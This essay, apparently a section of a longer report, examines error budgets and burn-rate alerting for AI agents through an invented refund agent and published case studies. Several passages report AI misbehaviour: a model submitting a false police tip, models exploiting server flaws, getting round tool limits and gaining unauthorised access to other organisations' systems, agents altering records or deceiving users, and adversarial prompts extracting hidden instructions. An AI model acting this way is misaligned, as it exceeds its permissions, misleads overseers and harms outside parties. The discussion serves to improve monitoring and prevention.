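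Staff time for review matters most when an error budget runs out. Reviewing every refund takes 33 hours a day, but the shop may have only 16, enough for 480 refunds. If staff picked these at random, the agent's escaped errors would fall from 40 a day to about 26, below the 30 that the target permits. If the error budget policy required a full review, staff would either fail to finish on the first day or rush and miss more errors.

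### When review hides the fault

Human review also makes the agent look better than it is. Suppose the shop reviews every refund only while the last 30 days contain more than 900 errors. The faulty instructions cause 40 errors a day without review and 10 with it.

The 30-day total starts at its usual 750 and passes 900 on day 11. One day of review brings it back to 900, so the shop stops reviewing. The next day the total is 915 and the review resumes. By day 30, the shop has started and stopped reviewing ten times. The total has never gone above 915, so a monthly report would show an agent almost exactly on target, although the agent still gets 4% of refunds wrong when no one reviews them.

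Microsoft's software already restricts an agent "until it recovers" when more than 1% of its actions violate policy, according to *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog. The post mentions no separate threshold for recovery. If the restriction removes the tools that the agent was misusing, the agent's violation rate may fall even though its behaviour hasn't improved.

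Using separate thresholds to start and stop reviews slows the cycle. *Eureka* (2026) analyses a research system that switches between two ways of working, and finds that small estimation errors can make it switch back and forth if the same threshold is used in both directions. Its solution is hysteresis, which means setting the threshold for switching on above the one for switching off. The shop could start reviewing above 900 errors and stop only at 810 or fewer.

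The gap has to exceed the noise in the measurement. A gap of 90 errors is about three times the typical random variation in the monthly total (27 errors). But if the shop grades only 200 refunds a day, its monthly estimate has a margin of about ±130 errors, so a gap of 90 is too small.

The lower threshold also has to be one that a healthy agent can reach. Hilton and colleagues suggest ending a freeze once 20% of the budget is free, which here means at most 720 errors. The refund agent makes 750 in a normal month, so its freeze would never end without reviewers' help.

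Two thresholds still don't end the cycle, because the total reflects both the agent's work and the reviewers' corrections. The shop can separate them by recording what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it. The error budget still counts the wrong refunds that reach customers, but the shop decides when to lift the review based on the agent's own error rate, which stays at 4% until somebody fixes the instructions.

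| Rule for lifting the review | Separate periods of review in 30 days | Days under review | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 errors or fewer | 10 | 10 | 900 |
| 810 errors or fewer | 2 | 12 | 840 |
| Agent's own error rate back below 3% | 1 | 19 | 630 |

The last rule costs the most staff time because the fault is still there. That gives the shop a reason to repair it. (The two-threshold rule doesn't fit the CASE formula. At 850 errors, the agent could be free or under review, depending on its history, whereas a function of the remaining budget allows only one answer.)

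### Careless reviewers and the way back

The agent's measured error rate is only as reliable as the reviewers who check its work. If the true error rate is 4% and reviewers catch 75% of wrong refunds, they will correct 3% of all refunds, and the agent will appear to be on target. If they grow tired and catch only half, they will correct 2%, even though the true rate is still 4%.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) base an agent's autonomy on this correction rate. They recognise the problem and recommend seeded checks, in which the operator slips in cases with known errors to see whether reviewers notice. If the shop's reviewers catch 150 of 200 seeded refunds, the shop can adjust the 3% figure up to 4%, as it would for a lenient model grader. It must stop the seeded refunds before they are paid. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) also proposes recording how long reviewers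 take, how often they reject something and how often they open the supporting evidence.

Both proposals let the system restrict an agent automatically but require a person to approve any increase in autonomy. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, goes further and lets any team member demote an agent without formal approval. Promotion takes at least three work cycles at the lowest level and eight at the highest step. This asymmetry makes sense when an error does more harm than an unneeded review. Demotion also needs some protection against noise, and HAIF requires two consecutive cycles above the error threshold unless the agent has made a critical error.

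There is little evidence for any particular threshold. Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and measured the quality of the answers, not whether the rules for promotion and demotion worked. Under those rules, an agent can be promoted only if its correction rate is lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier, so an agent that never needed correcting could not be promoted.

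*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a suggestion to give agents more autonomy once people approve about 95% of their proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the figure. It advises teams to decide what difference in performance would justify the change, then collect enough cases to detect it. The shop needs about 3,700 graded refunds to tell the refund agent's normal 2.5% from the permitted 3%, which takes four days if people review every refund. The small agent with one task an hour would need five months, so its own record may never justify giving it more autonomy.

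The record also has to cover the work the agent will get back. If the shop has limited the agent to refunds under $50, a good error rate on those doesn't show how well it would handle larger ones. The agent could draft the larger refunds without sending them, so staff can compare its drafts with their own decisions.

### Failures the team did not cause

Suppose the refund agent's model supplier updates the model, and errors rise to 6% for five days before the shop finds a fix. The extra 175 errors bring the month's total to 925. The shop's engineers changed nothing, so they may object to losing their error budget.

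Errors caused by a supplier's model should still count against the budget, because it measures what customers experience, and a customer with the wrong refund doesn't care whose software caused it. But the shop's response can depend on the cause. Freezing its own changes wouldn't fix the supplier's model, and might delay new instructions that would compensate for the fault. Reviewing more refunds until the fault is fixed would help.

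Thurgood's exemption for failures caused by another team applies only if that team has frozen its own releases, which a model supplier is unlikely to do for one customer. Hilton and colleagues suggest discussing the platform's past reliability with its owners and, if reliability is unlikely to improve, building a service that can tolerate the platform's failures. For the shop, this might mean keeping a second model ready and testing the agent every night on refunds with known answers.

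Responsibility also depends on what the shop could have prevented. If it could have stayed on a fixed version of the model but accepted automatic updates, its own procedure was at fault. If the supplier gave notice before withdrawing the old version, the shop had time to test the new one. Only an unannounced change was outside its control, and even then the shop could have limited the harm by detecting the change sooner.

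A model change can be a separate reason to reduce an agent's autonomy, even before any errors appear. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to current conditions. Last month's 3,700 graded refunds still accurately describe the old model's performance, but they don't show how the new one will behave. Under this approach, the agent loses some authority because the evidence no longer supports it, even if no one has shown that the new model is worse. The researchers tried the idea in a financial trading prototype with a simulated broker, and they limit their conclusions to that prototype.

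*Soei* (2026), a proposal for programming agents, instead demotes an agent once a measurement has passed its threshold, for example after a model upgrade. That avoids needless restrictions but lets some errors through first. The better choice depends on how quickly the operator can collect new evidence. The refund agent could regain its autonomy after four days of full review, so a precautionary restriction would be brief. For the agent that would need five months, the shop might prefer to compare the two models on recorded tasks and then watch the new one closely.

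### An unspent budget

Suppose again that a better model halves the refund agent's errors before checks. With the check at its middle setting, 375 errors still get through, and the shop has used only 42% of its budget. The shop should first make sure the surplus is real, because a lenient grader, an easy month, late complaints or human reviewers could produce the same figure.

If a service meets its objective with little effort and its users are satisfied, Google suggests either releasing changes faster or moving engineers to services that need them more. The shop could use part of its surplus to test a cheaper model. If the new model handled 50 refunds a day for two weeks and got 10% wrong, it would make 70 errors, which is well within the budget. The shop would still have to find and correct those refunds.

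Loosening the runtime check, however, would lose the shop money, even though the 525 errors that would escape at the loose setting are well within the budget. The 150 extra errors would cost $3,000, while avoiding 234 false blocks would save about $1,400 at $6 each. Loosening the check would pay only if a false block cost more than about $13.

Keeping the 97% target also has a drawback, because errors could more than double before the budget ran out. A 98% target would allow 600 errors. That leaves room for one day like the one with the outdated policy, which would add about 190 errors, but not for two. A 97.5% target would just cover two such days. The people who approved the original target should choose among these targets using the new costs of preventing errors, and should wait until the better performance has lasted more than a month.

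## Which failures should not be put in an error budget?

An error budget permits a certain amount of failure. This is reasonable if failures are about equally bad, no single one does great harm, the operator can fix each one afterwards, and someone notices it. A web page that fails to load meets all four conditions, but even for ordinary services the method is a simplification. Google lists harm to users, loss of trust and damage to a company's reputation among the possible effects of a failure. It says some of these are very hard to measure, so it uses unplanned downtime to keep the problem manageable.

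Most of the refund agent's errors meet the conditions too. If it pays $18 instead of $15, the shop loses $3, and if it pays too little, the shop can send the rest. But the same agent could email one customer's address to another, and nobody can take that message back. (All figures for the refund agent are still invented.)

### Rare and serious actions

In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in the public tip form. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It also claimed to have seen someone matching the description nearby, although the site gave no description of the killer.

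Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic's models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

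A percentage target would almost certainly not have flagged the tip. The model's job was to invent a task and complete it, so an indicator of completed tasks would probably have counted the tip as a success. Even if a grader had marked it as a failure, it would have used little of the budget. If the test covered 100,000 pages with a 99.9% target (invented figures), the budget would permit 100 failures, and the tip would use 1% of it. Anthropic also found the tip six weeks after it would have dropped out of a 30-day window.

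Each event can trigger an alert, whatever the rate. For example, the software could page someone whenever an agent submits a form to an outside organisation. The rule would have to be narrow, because search boxes are forms too, and an agent that browses random pages may use hundreds of them.

Limiting the agent's permissions would have been better still. Anthropic had told the model not to open or use accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but it had not forbidden it to submit forms in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). An instruction works only if its writer thought of the case and the model obeys. If all the agent's web traffic had passed through a program that blocked form submissions to unapproved sites, the tip would not have left Anthropic's network.

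Blocking forms would not have stopped everything in the report. In one case Bot Mutiny describes, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool it needed on a university's server. It found a script there that returned any file on request, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands on the server. Anthropic has since built software that blocked all the reported cases when tested against them. This is weak evidence that it would block new ones, because Anthropic already knew what the reported actions looked like. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring, which protects against more but rules out tests that need the live web.

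Anthropic considers the impact of these cases minimal. For the false tip, that was partly luck, since the tip might have reached a detective.

The shop also couldn't verify a target strict enough for such actions. If the refund agent leaks no addresses in 30,000 tasks, its true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000 (with 95% confidence), or three a month. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tasks without a leak, or more than eight years of work.

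### Small errors as a warning of large ones

A defender of budgets might reply that a team with fewer ordinary errors will also have fewer disasters. Surfing Complexity's *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich* (2021), a blog post by a software engineer, traces this idea to an insurance company's study of workplace accidents. In 1931, Heinrich reported 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury, and concluded that preventing the small accidents would also prevent the injuries.

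Later research contradicted him. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig went six years without an injury before it exploded in 2010. Airlines with more non-fatal incidents had a lower risk of passenger deaths, and a study of Finnish construction found that fatalities were lower where incident rates were higher. The post argues that error budgets have the same weakness because they mostly give information about minor incidents. Near misses don't affect the indicator.

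None of these examples comes from software, and they show only that the link can fail, so it may still hold in some systems. It seems doubtful for the refund agent, because wrong amounts come from outdated policies and arithmetic errors, while a leaked address comes from access to other customers' records. Fixing the causes of wrong amounts would not prevent leaks. The shop can learn more about leaks from near misses, such as replies that a runtime check blocked because they contained another customer's address. It should read these individually, even in months when plenty of the error budget remains.

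### Failures nobody detects

An undetected failure doesn't count against the error budget. Bajaj collected 50 incidents to find out how common such failures are. Fourteen are composites based on anonymised company cases, and the other 36 come from public sources such as court documents, regulators' filings and the press. In 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and people found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

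| Type of failure | Public incidents | Found without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation (the measurement itself failed) | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 |

Bajaj discusses a case similar to the refund agent's. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip, although the airline had no such policy. Nothing checked the chatbot's claims against the airline's policy, so the conversation looked like a success until a tribunal held the airline liable.

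The 53% is not an estimate for AI systems in general. The sample probably overrepresents silent failures, because incidents that reach a court or a regulator have usually done harm already, and incidents that an alert stops within minutes seldom become public. But it also leaves out every failure that nobody has found. Evaluation failures are silent by Bajaj's definition, and without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The public sources also cover the Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and is not a language model.

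Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer agreed on the type of failure in all 20 incidents that both labelled, but they did not compare their labels for whether an alert had fired. The data therefore support the modest conclusion that serious failures often become public without an alert firing.

All monitoring has this weakness, though a budget based on random grading has less of it than most alerts do. If the shop grades 200 random refunds a day, it will find wrong amounts that no customer has complained about. But a sample of one task in five has an 80% chance of missing a single grave error, so the shop has to search every record for such errors.

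Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. A 99.9% target would have permitted about 141 failures in that scan. The scan missed the fourth incident, from January 2026, because it did not cover the set of transcripts containing it, and Anthropic found that incident only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

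Bajaj also distinguishes failures that adding a monitor would reveal from those that no available signal can reveal. The shop could have caught an error like Air Canada's by comparing each reply with the current policy. But if it doesn't ask for a photo when a parcel is reported damaged, grading can't show whether the parcel was damaged. It has to collect new evidence or accept that it can't measure that error.

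### Attackers who look for the failing cases

An error rate measured on past requests is a poor guide to what happens when someone searches for requests that make the agent fail. Bajaj gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose users extracted its hidden instructions in February 2023 by trying adversarial prompts.

Suppose one wording in 1,000 makes the refund agent pay $500 for a parcel that did arrive. An honest customer will hardly ever use that wording, but an attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it repeatedly. Thirty such refunds would cost the shop $15,000, nearly as much as the $18,000 cost of all 900 ordinary errors in its budget, yet they would use only 3.3% of that budget. Even if all 30 came on the same day, spread evenly, the burn rate would stay below 2 and nobody would get a page.

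The shop can still measure how often deliberate attacks succeed in its own tests, and it should keep that figure separate from the error rate on ordinary requests. Even if the test results are good, the shop needs a cap on payments to limit its losses, because a real attacker may try something the testers did not. If the agent can pay each customer at most $100 a month without approval, one account can't take more than that, whatever the customer writes. The shop also needs an alert for similar claims from many accounts, since an attacker could open new ones.

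### A good average and a badly served group

An overall figure of 97% doesn't show which customers get the errors. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers write in Polish, which makes 1,500 tasks in the window. The agent gets 450 of those wrong, and another 450 of the remaining 28,500. The total of 900 errors is exactly on target, but the error rate is 30% for customers who write in Polish and 1.6% for everyone else.

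Bajaj recommends calculating indicators for each group of users as well as overall. With its own 97% target, the Polish group would have a budget of 45 errors, which the agent would use up in three days. This solves the problem when a group is easy to identify and the difference is large.

Smaller differences are harder to establish. If the shop grades one Polish task in five, it has 300 grades a month, and a measured error rate of 5% has a margin of about ±2.5 percentage points. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the shop would average one a month. It might therefore follow only a few groups it has reason to worry about, and pool several months of data before concluding that a small difference is real. Some groups, such as customers with a disability, may not appear in its records, so it would need interviews or test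 cases for them.

### Pressure on the measure

When a team needs a low enough error rate to release changes, it has a reason to lower that rate however it can. The refund team could hand the hardest 10% of tasks to staff. If those 3,000 tasks contained 500 of the 900 errors, the agent's error rate would fall from 3% to 1.5% even though the agent was no better at the work. Handing them over could still be sensible, because customers would receive fewer wrong refunds, but it would be misleading to report the new error rate without mentioning the 3,000 tasks.

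Counting serious failures against an error budget can also tempt a team to search for them less, because any it finds in old records use up the budget. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but thought it showed the need for independent verification. The shop can apply the same principle on a small scale by giving the grading to people whose work the budget doesn't restrict.

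Training can put similar pressure on the agent itself. When developers train a model to score well with a grader, its scores can keep rising after people start to prefer its answers less. Bajaj also cites a study by Pandey in which the variety of a system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5 over five periods. Monitoring accuracy alone would have missed this, because accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88.

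An agent can also interfere with the evidence. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a regularly updated list, includes 25 incidents in which agents both exceeded their task and were deceptive in some way. In five, they took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is reassuring only if someone does the monitoring and the agent can't edit the logs.

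These problems are a reason to protect the indicator rather than abandon it. Without one, a shop would judge the agent by impressions and complaints, which people can also manipulate. To protect the indicator, the shop can keep some test cases secret, store the grades where neither the team nor the agent can change them, and always show the error rate beside the share of tasks the agent finishes.

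### A rule for sorting failures

The shop can sort each kind of failure by asking these questions in order:

1. Could a single failure do harm that the shop can't undo or can't afford? If so, prevent it by design, and page someone if it happens anyway.
2. Does each failure need its own response, or could someone repeat it on purpose? If so, alert on each one.
3. Can the shop detect the failure, at least by grading a random sample? If so, put it in an error budget. If not, a person should handle that kind of task until the shop can.

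| Failure | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Amount wrong by less than $5 | Error budget, measured by random grading |
| Correct refund sent late | Separate budget for speed |
| Two payments for one order | Payment system refuses the second, and a ticket records the attempt |
| Similar false claims from many accounts | Cap on refunds per customer, and an alert on each cluster |
| One customer's address sent to another | Agent can read only the current customer's record, and any leak pages someone |

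Google's fastest alert gives a rough guide to when an error budget is too small to be useful. It fires when a service uses 2% of its budget in an hour, so with a budget of 50 failures or fewer, every failure pages someone. A team in that position should drop the percentage target and keep alerting on each failure, because the budget adds only a document implying that the first 50 are acceptable.

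The barriers that prevent these failures also need monitoring. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model attacked a real company's website in four runs. The shop should therefore test its barriers regularly, for example by having a test agent request another customer's record every day and paging someone if the request succeeds.

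A system can also combine prevention with alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Should the target for the worst failures be zero?

Any target other than zero is hard to defend for leaked addresses. A shop that budgeted for three leaks a month would be telling its staff that the first two needed no attention. If it counted leaks under the general 97% target, it would be accepting them without having decided to. With a target of zero, every leak is a fault that someone must investigate. Google observes that safety-critical systems usually have their risk tolerance built into the product definition, so the team running such a system doesn't renegotiate it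 each month.

One argument against a target of zero failures is that it can produce constant alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies as leaks, and the agent leaks one address a year. The shop would get about 360 false alarms for each real one, and its staff would soon stop reading them. Error budgets also don't work with a zero target. Calculating the burn rate would require dividing by zero, and a single failure would freeze all changes for a month, even after the shop had fixed the cause.

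Zero targets may also have worse effects. Surfing Complexity cites a study by Sherratt and Dainty, which found more major injuries and deaths at UK construction companies with a zero-accident policy than at those without one. Companies with more dangerous projects may be more likely to adopt such policies, so the policies may not have caused the injuries. Still, the finding suggests that declaring a target of zero can't replace removing the danger.

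The objection about alarms is about the detector. A check that compares each outgoing address with the customer's record would raise far fewer false alarms than a model asked whether a reply "looks unsafe". The shop can also page someone only when a leak gets out, and log blocked attempts for later review. The target of zero then determines which events people must investigate, with no burn rate or automatic freeze.

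On balance, zero is the better target for a short list of failures that the shop can prevent by design and is willing to stop the agent over. If the shop knows that some failures will happen and intends to keep the agent running anyway, a target of zero is misleading. It should instead write down how many it expects, why it accepts them and what it will do for the people affected.

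## What evidence is there that this way of alerting works?

Budget-based alerts should reduce needless alerts without missing real trouble. So far, the case for them has rested on arithmetic and Google's experience, even for failures that suit an error budget. The clearest published figures for ordinary online services come from a three-month trial in one department of a fashion retailer, and nobody seems to have published any for AI agents.

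### Before and after at Zalando

In 2016, Zalando, an online fashion retailer, introduced separate objectives for each of the many small programs behind its website. Alves (2022) explains in *Operation-Based SLOs* why they had little effect. Teams received weekly reports but didn't use them to choose between new features and reliability. A single product depended on many programs, so product managers struggled to connect the figures to what customers experienced.

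Zalando then set objectives for things customers do, such as placing an order, and a senior manager approved each one. Software called Adaptive Paging traced each failure through the system and paged the team closest to its source. At first it sent a page whenever the error rate exceeded what the objective allowed. Short bursts of errors caused so many pages that engineers began adding exceptions by trial and error. The company therefore switched to Google's burn-rate method.

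Teams were slow to adopt the new alerts, and those that did kept their old ones running. To get evidence, Zalando's reliability department tried the method on its own systems for three months. Each week it reviewed its alerts and incidents to decide which cause-based alerts it could safely turn off. The share of false alerts fell from 56% to 0%, and the number of alerts fell from 2 to 0.14 a day. The department turned off more than 30 alerts and says it missed no relevant user-facing incident. On-call staff complained that their shifts had become too calm, so the department now runs regular exercises to keep them in practice.

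These results are encouraging, but they rest on few alerts. An average of 0.14 alerts a day is about 13 in three months. Even if none of those 13 was false, the true share of false alerts could be as high as 21% (with 95% confidence). Genuine alerts also fell, from about 0.88 a day to 0.14. Many of the alerts that disappeared may have been duplicates or faults that users never noticed, but the only evidence for that is the department's own judgement of which incidents were relevant.

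The department also adopted new indicators and burn-rate alerts while it was clearing out old alerts every week, and the trial had no comparison group. Turning off 30 poor alerts would have reduced false alarms under any method. The trial shows that a team can remove most of its alerts without obvious harm, but it doesn't show that burn-rate alerts caused the drop in false alarms.

### SoundCloud's version

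SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros* describes how the music-streaming company adopted the four pairs of windows and burn rates that Google recommends. The company also added a delay, which Google advises against. The error rate has to stay above the threshold for two minutes before the fastest page fires, 15 minutes before the slower page and an hour before a ticket.

The delay is for services that have just started receiving traffic. They have no earlier requests to average in, so a brief burst of errors can trigger all four alerts at once. A newly launched agent would have the same problem, because a failed first task would make the error rate 100% in every window. But a two-minute delay wouldn't help an agent that handles one task an hour.

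SoundCloud reports "great success" but doesn't say how many alerts it had before or after the change. It does have a good way to look for missed incidents. Automated probes imitate typical use of the site, and the company uses their results to judge whether it met its availability goals. The probes don't page anyone, so when they find a problem, engineers can check whether the ordinary alerts caught it. An agent's operator could do the same by having people grade a random sample of tasks.

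### Needless alerts in large cloud systems

Research on cloud providers confirms that needless alerts are a serious problem. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, analysed more than 4 million alerts from two years at Huawei Cloud and surveyed 18 on-call engineers. Alert storms, defined as more than 100 alerts from one region in an hour, occurred weekly or even daily, and 17 of the 18 engineers said the storms greatly fatigued them. One storm produced 2,751 alerts in five hours, and about 30% of each hour's alerts were the same lowest-severity warning. Engineers write rules to block such alerts when they consider them noise.

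The findings give some support to alerting on symptoms. Many of Huawei's rules monitored infrastructure, such as processor use, but cloud services can tolerate many infrastructure faults without affecting customers. Thirteen of the 18 engineers said that unsuitable or outdated rules hindered their work a lot. Huawei already had guidelines instructing engineers to monitor measurements closely related to service quality, but the engineers did not follow them strictly. Yang and colleagues did not test whether alerts based on objectives would have worked better.

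A different remedy is to filter out alerts that fire almost constantly, whether or not anything is wrong. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, and some produced tens of thousands a day without a single failure. To find the constant alerts, the researchers added an artificial alert that fires every minute and trained a model to identify real alerts that tend to occur alongside it. In tests on four services, filtering these out removed between 93.8% and 95.5% of alerts.

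Zalando cut its alerts by 93%. A filter that uses no objective can achieve the same reduction, so a large fall in alerts is weak evidence for objectives. Such a filter could also be risky for an agent. If faulty instructions made 6% of refunds wrong for weeks, an alert on wrong refunds might fire so steadily that the filter removed it. A burn-rate alert would keep a ticket open until somebody fixed the instructions.

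### When objectives change nothing

Some strong criticism of this method comes from people who sell it. Alex Hidalgo and Brian Singer of Nobl9, both formerly of Google, described on Google's podcast about site reliability engineering how companies fail with service-level objectives.

The most common failure they described is imposing objectives on teams from outside. A company may require every team to have an objective, or give every part of its software the same 200-millisecond limit even though the parts do different work. Teams then create a few objectives to satisfy the requirement and never look at them again. Nobl9 lost one of its first customers this way. Hidalgo and the customer's project leader concluded that nobody had spent enough time explaining to staff why the objectives were useful.

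An indicator can also lose its meaning when users change how they use the service. For the refund agent, this could happen if customers began to ask for exchanges and the grader still checked only refunds. Like Google, Singer recommends regular reviews, because teams stop basing decisions on figures they no longer believe.

Hidalgo also thinks Google's books put too much emphasis on the rule that teams release features while some budget remains and work on reliability once it is gone. Some teams don't control the code they run, so they can't stop releases. According to Singer, some companies decide they can't follow this rule and reject objectives altogether. Hidalgo prefers to treat the budget as information for decisions, and has found objectives most useful in weekly reviews rather than for alerts. But Zalando also had weekly reports early on, and little changed until senior managers became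 responsible for the targets.

Neither guest said how often these failures occur, and both stand to gain commercially if the answer is better adoption. If every failure can be blamed on a company's culture, none can count as evidence against the method. A fair assessment should include the cost of training, meetings and reviews, because a method that works only with all of these costs more than applying its formulas alone.

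### Services that run on language models

Ordinary monitoring seems to work less well for language models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services, using records from June 2020 to February 2024.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
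|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, rather than monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to limit the damage (relative units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The monitors for AI services therefore appeared to miss more incidents and raise more false alarms. Among serious incidents, 14.5% involved invalid output from the model, and users were often the ones who noticed. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. One example in the study fires when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, so it would miss wrong answers.

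Immaturity may explain part of the difference, because 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. The data are also almost three years old. Chen and colleagues show that there was a problem, but they did not test whether error budgets would solve it.

A platform team at Bloomberg has applied service-level objectives to language models, mainly to measure speed and availability. The main example in *Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025), a talk at the SREcon conference, is time to first token, which is how long a user waits for the first piece of a reply. The objective is for 99.9% of traffic to receive the first token within 500 milliseconds, measured over a rolling day. Another example requires 99.9% of calls to return no server error.

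Neither objective would detect a wrong refund, and the first doesn't measure how long a refund takes. If the agent makes 20 model calls in a row, each could start promptly while the whole task still takes several minutes.

Griffith and Furino list correctness among the main issues with language models and mention using one model to judge another, but they give no example objective for correctness. This omission is understandable for a team that only supplies the models. The talk's dashboards are demonstrations, so they aren't evidence of how well the alerts work. OpenSearch's example also lacks an objective for correctness. Grafana Labs proposes objectives for answer quality but reports no results.

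### Goals instead of objectives

Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, launched AI agents in November that help run other software (Honeycomb, 2026). Teams give the agents goals, and the agents investigate problems and act within set limits. Honeycomb's *Goals Are SLOs for an Agentic World* (2026) argues that objectives were always meant to prompt discussion of what good service looks like, and that these agents extend the same idea.

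This is a vendor's position, and it blurs the useful distinction between a goal, which an agent works towards, and an objective, which people use to measure whether the work was good enough. If the shop told an agent to "keep refunds accurate", it would still have to define accuracy, set a target and grade the results independently.

Honeycomb's *A Month of Goal Agents & Findings in Production* (2026) gives examples from the company's own use of these agents. The agents found a gradual slowdown, ways to spend less on language models, and a change in monitoring data that had broken an alert. A burn-rate ticket might also have caught the slowdown if the service had an objective for speed. But a few useful findings can't show how much the agents missed or how often they reported something that didn't matter.

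### The missing record

No operator appears to have published an agent's objective together with the budget it used and the alerts it raised. *The CASE Framework* proposes an error budget for agents but provides no such record.

The closest evidence comes from *When Errors Become Narratives*, which studies a personal-assistant system that has been running continuously since March 2026 and monitors service-level objectives. In eight weeks, the researcher documented 22 incidents in which automated checks had stayed green while something was wrong. A person reading the system's output found about 70% of these failures, which had lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The study included only failures that had gone unnoticed at first, so the 70% doesn't apply to failures in general.

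For months, 67 checks in the same system always passed because they ran empty code. The operator discovered this after deliberately breaking something a new check should have caught. Anyone relying on burn-rate alerts for an agent should test them the same way, for example by adding known wrong results to a copy of the data.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

Researchers could get the missing evidence by replaying the same recorded tasks under fixed thresholds and under budget-based alerts. The records would need to show when each task finished and when its grade arrived, so that no alert could use a grade before it arrived. Researchers would then count each method's missed incidents and needless pages, and measure how long it took to detect problems.

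People should decide which periods were incidents based on harm to customers, before they see any alerts. Google defines a significant event by how much of the error budget it uses, so that definition would unfairly favor budget-based alerts.

A fair comparison also needs a sensible fixed threshold, because Google's ten-minute rule has such poor precision that it would be too easy to beat. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the refund agent's alert checks once an hour and pages someone if at least 10% of that hour's refunds were wrong. At the agent's usual 2.5% error rate, chance alone would trigger about three needless pages a month. But if an outdated policy made 20% of refunds wrong, the alert would usually fire within an hour, after about eight wrong refunds. The burn-rate page would take more than five hours and allow 44. At $20 per wrong refund, the fixed threshold would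 save about $720, which may well be worth three interruptions.

For the refund agent, a threshold of 10% wrong refunds in an hour is a burn rate of 3.3. Any fixed threshold on wrong refunds can be written as a burn rate, so the replay should separate the benefit of measuring the right thing from the benefit of using Google's windows and settings. It could do this by comparing three sets of alerts.

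| Alerts | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds on causes | Page when the order database is slow |
| Fixed threshold on wrong results | Page when 10% of an hour's refunds are wrong |
| Budget-based alerts on wrong results | Page at a burn rate of 14.4 or 6, with long and short windows |

If most of the improvement came from the second set, teams should improve grading before they adjust burn rates. Researchers should tune each set on one period and test it on a later one, as with the thresholds of runtime checks.

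Incidents are rare, so the test would need a lot of data. Suppose a quarter of all incidents were caught by budget-based alerts but missed by the fixed threshold, and the reverse never happened. Researchers would need about 24 incidents, six of them caught only by the budget-based alerts, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. One agent with two incidents a month would take a year to produce that many. To collect the data sooner, several operators could pool their records, or researchers could insert faults with known starting times.

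Inserted faults would also help with a bias against slower alerts in the incident records. A real incident ends when somebody fixes it, so a slower alert may seem to have missed a problem it would have caught an hour later. Testers can leave an inserted fault running until every alert has had time to fire.

A replay can't show whether people respond faster or more carefully when they receive fewer pages, which is a large part of the argument for reducing them. To find out, an operator would have to test the different alerts with real teams, perhaps in alternate months, and compare how quickly people fixed problems.
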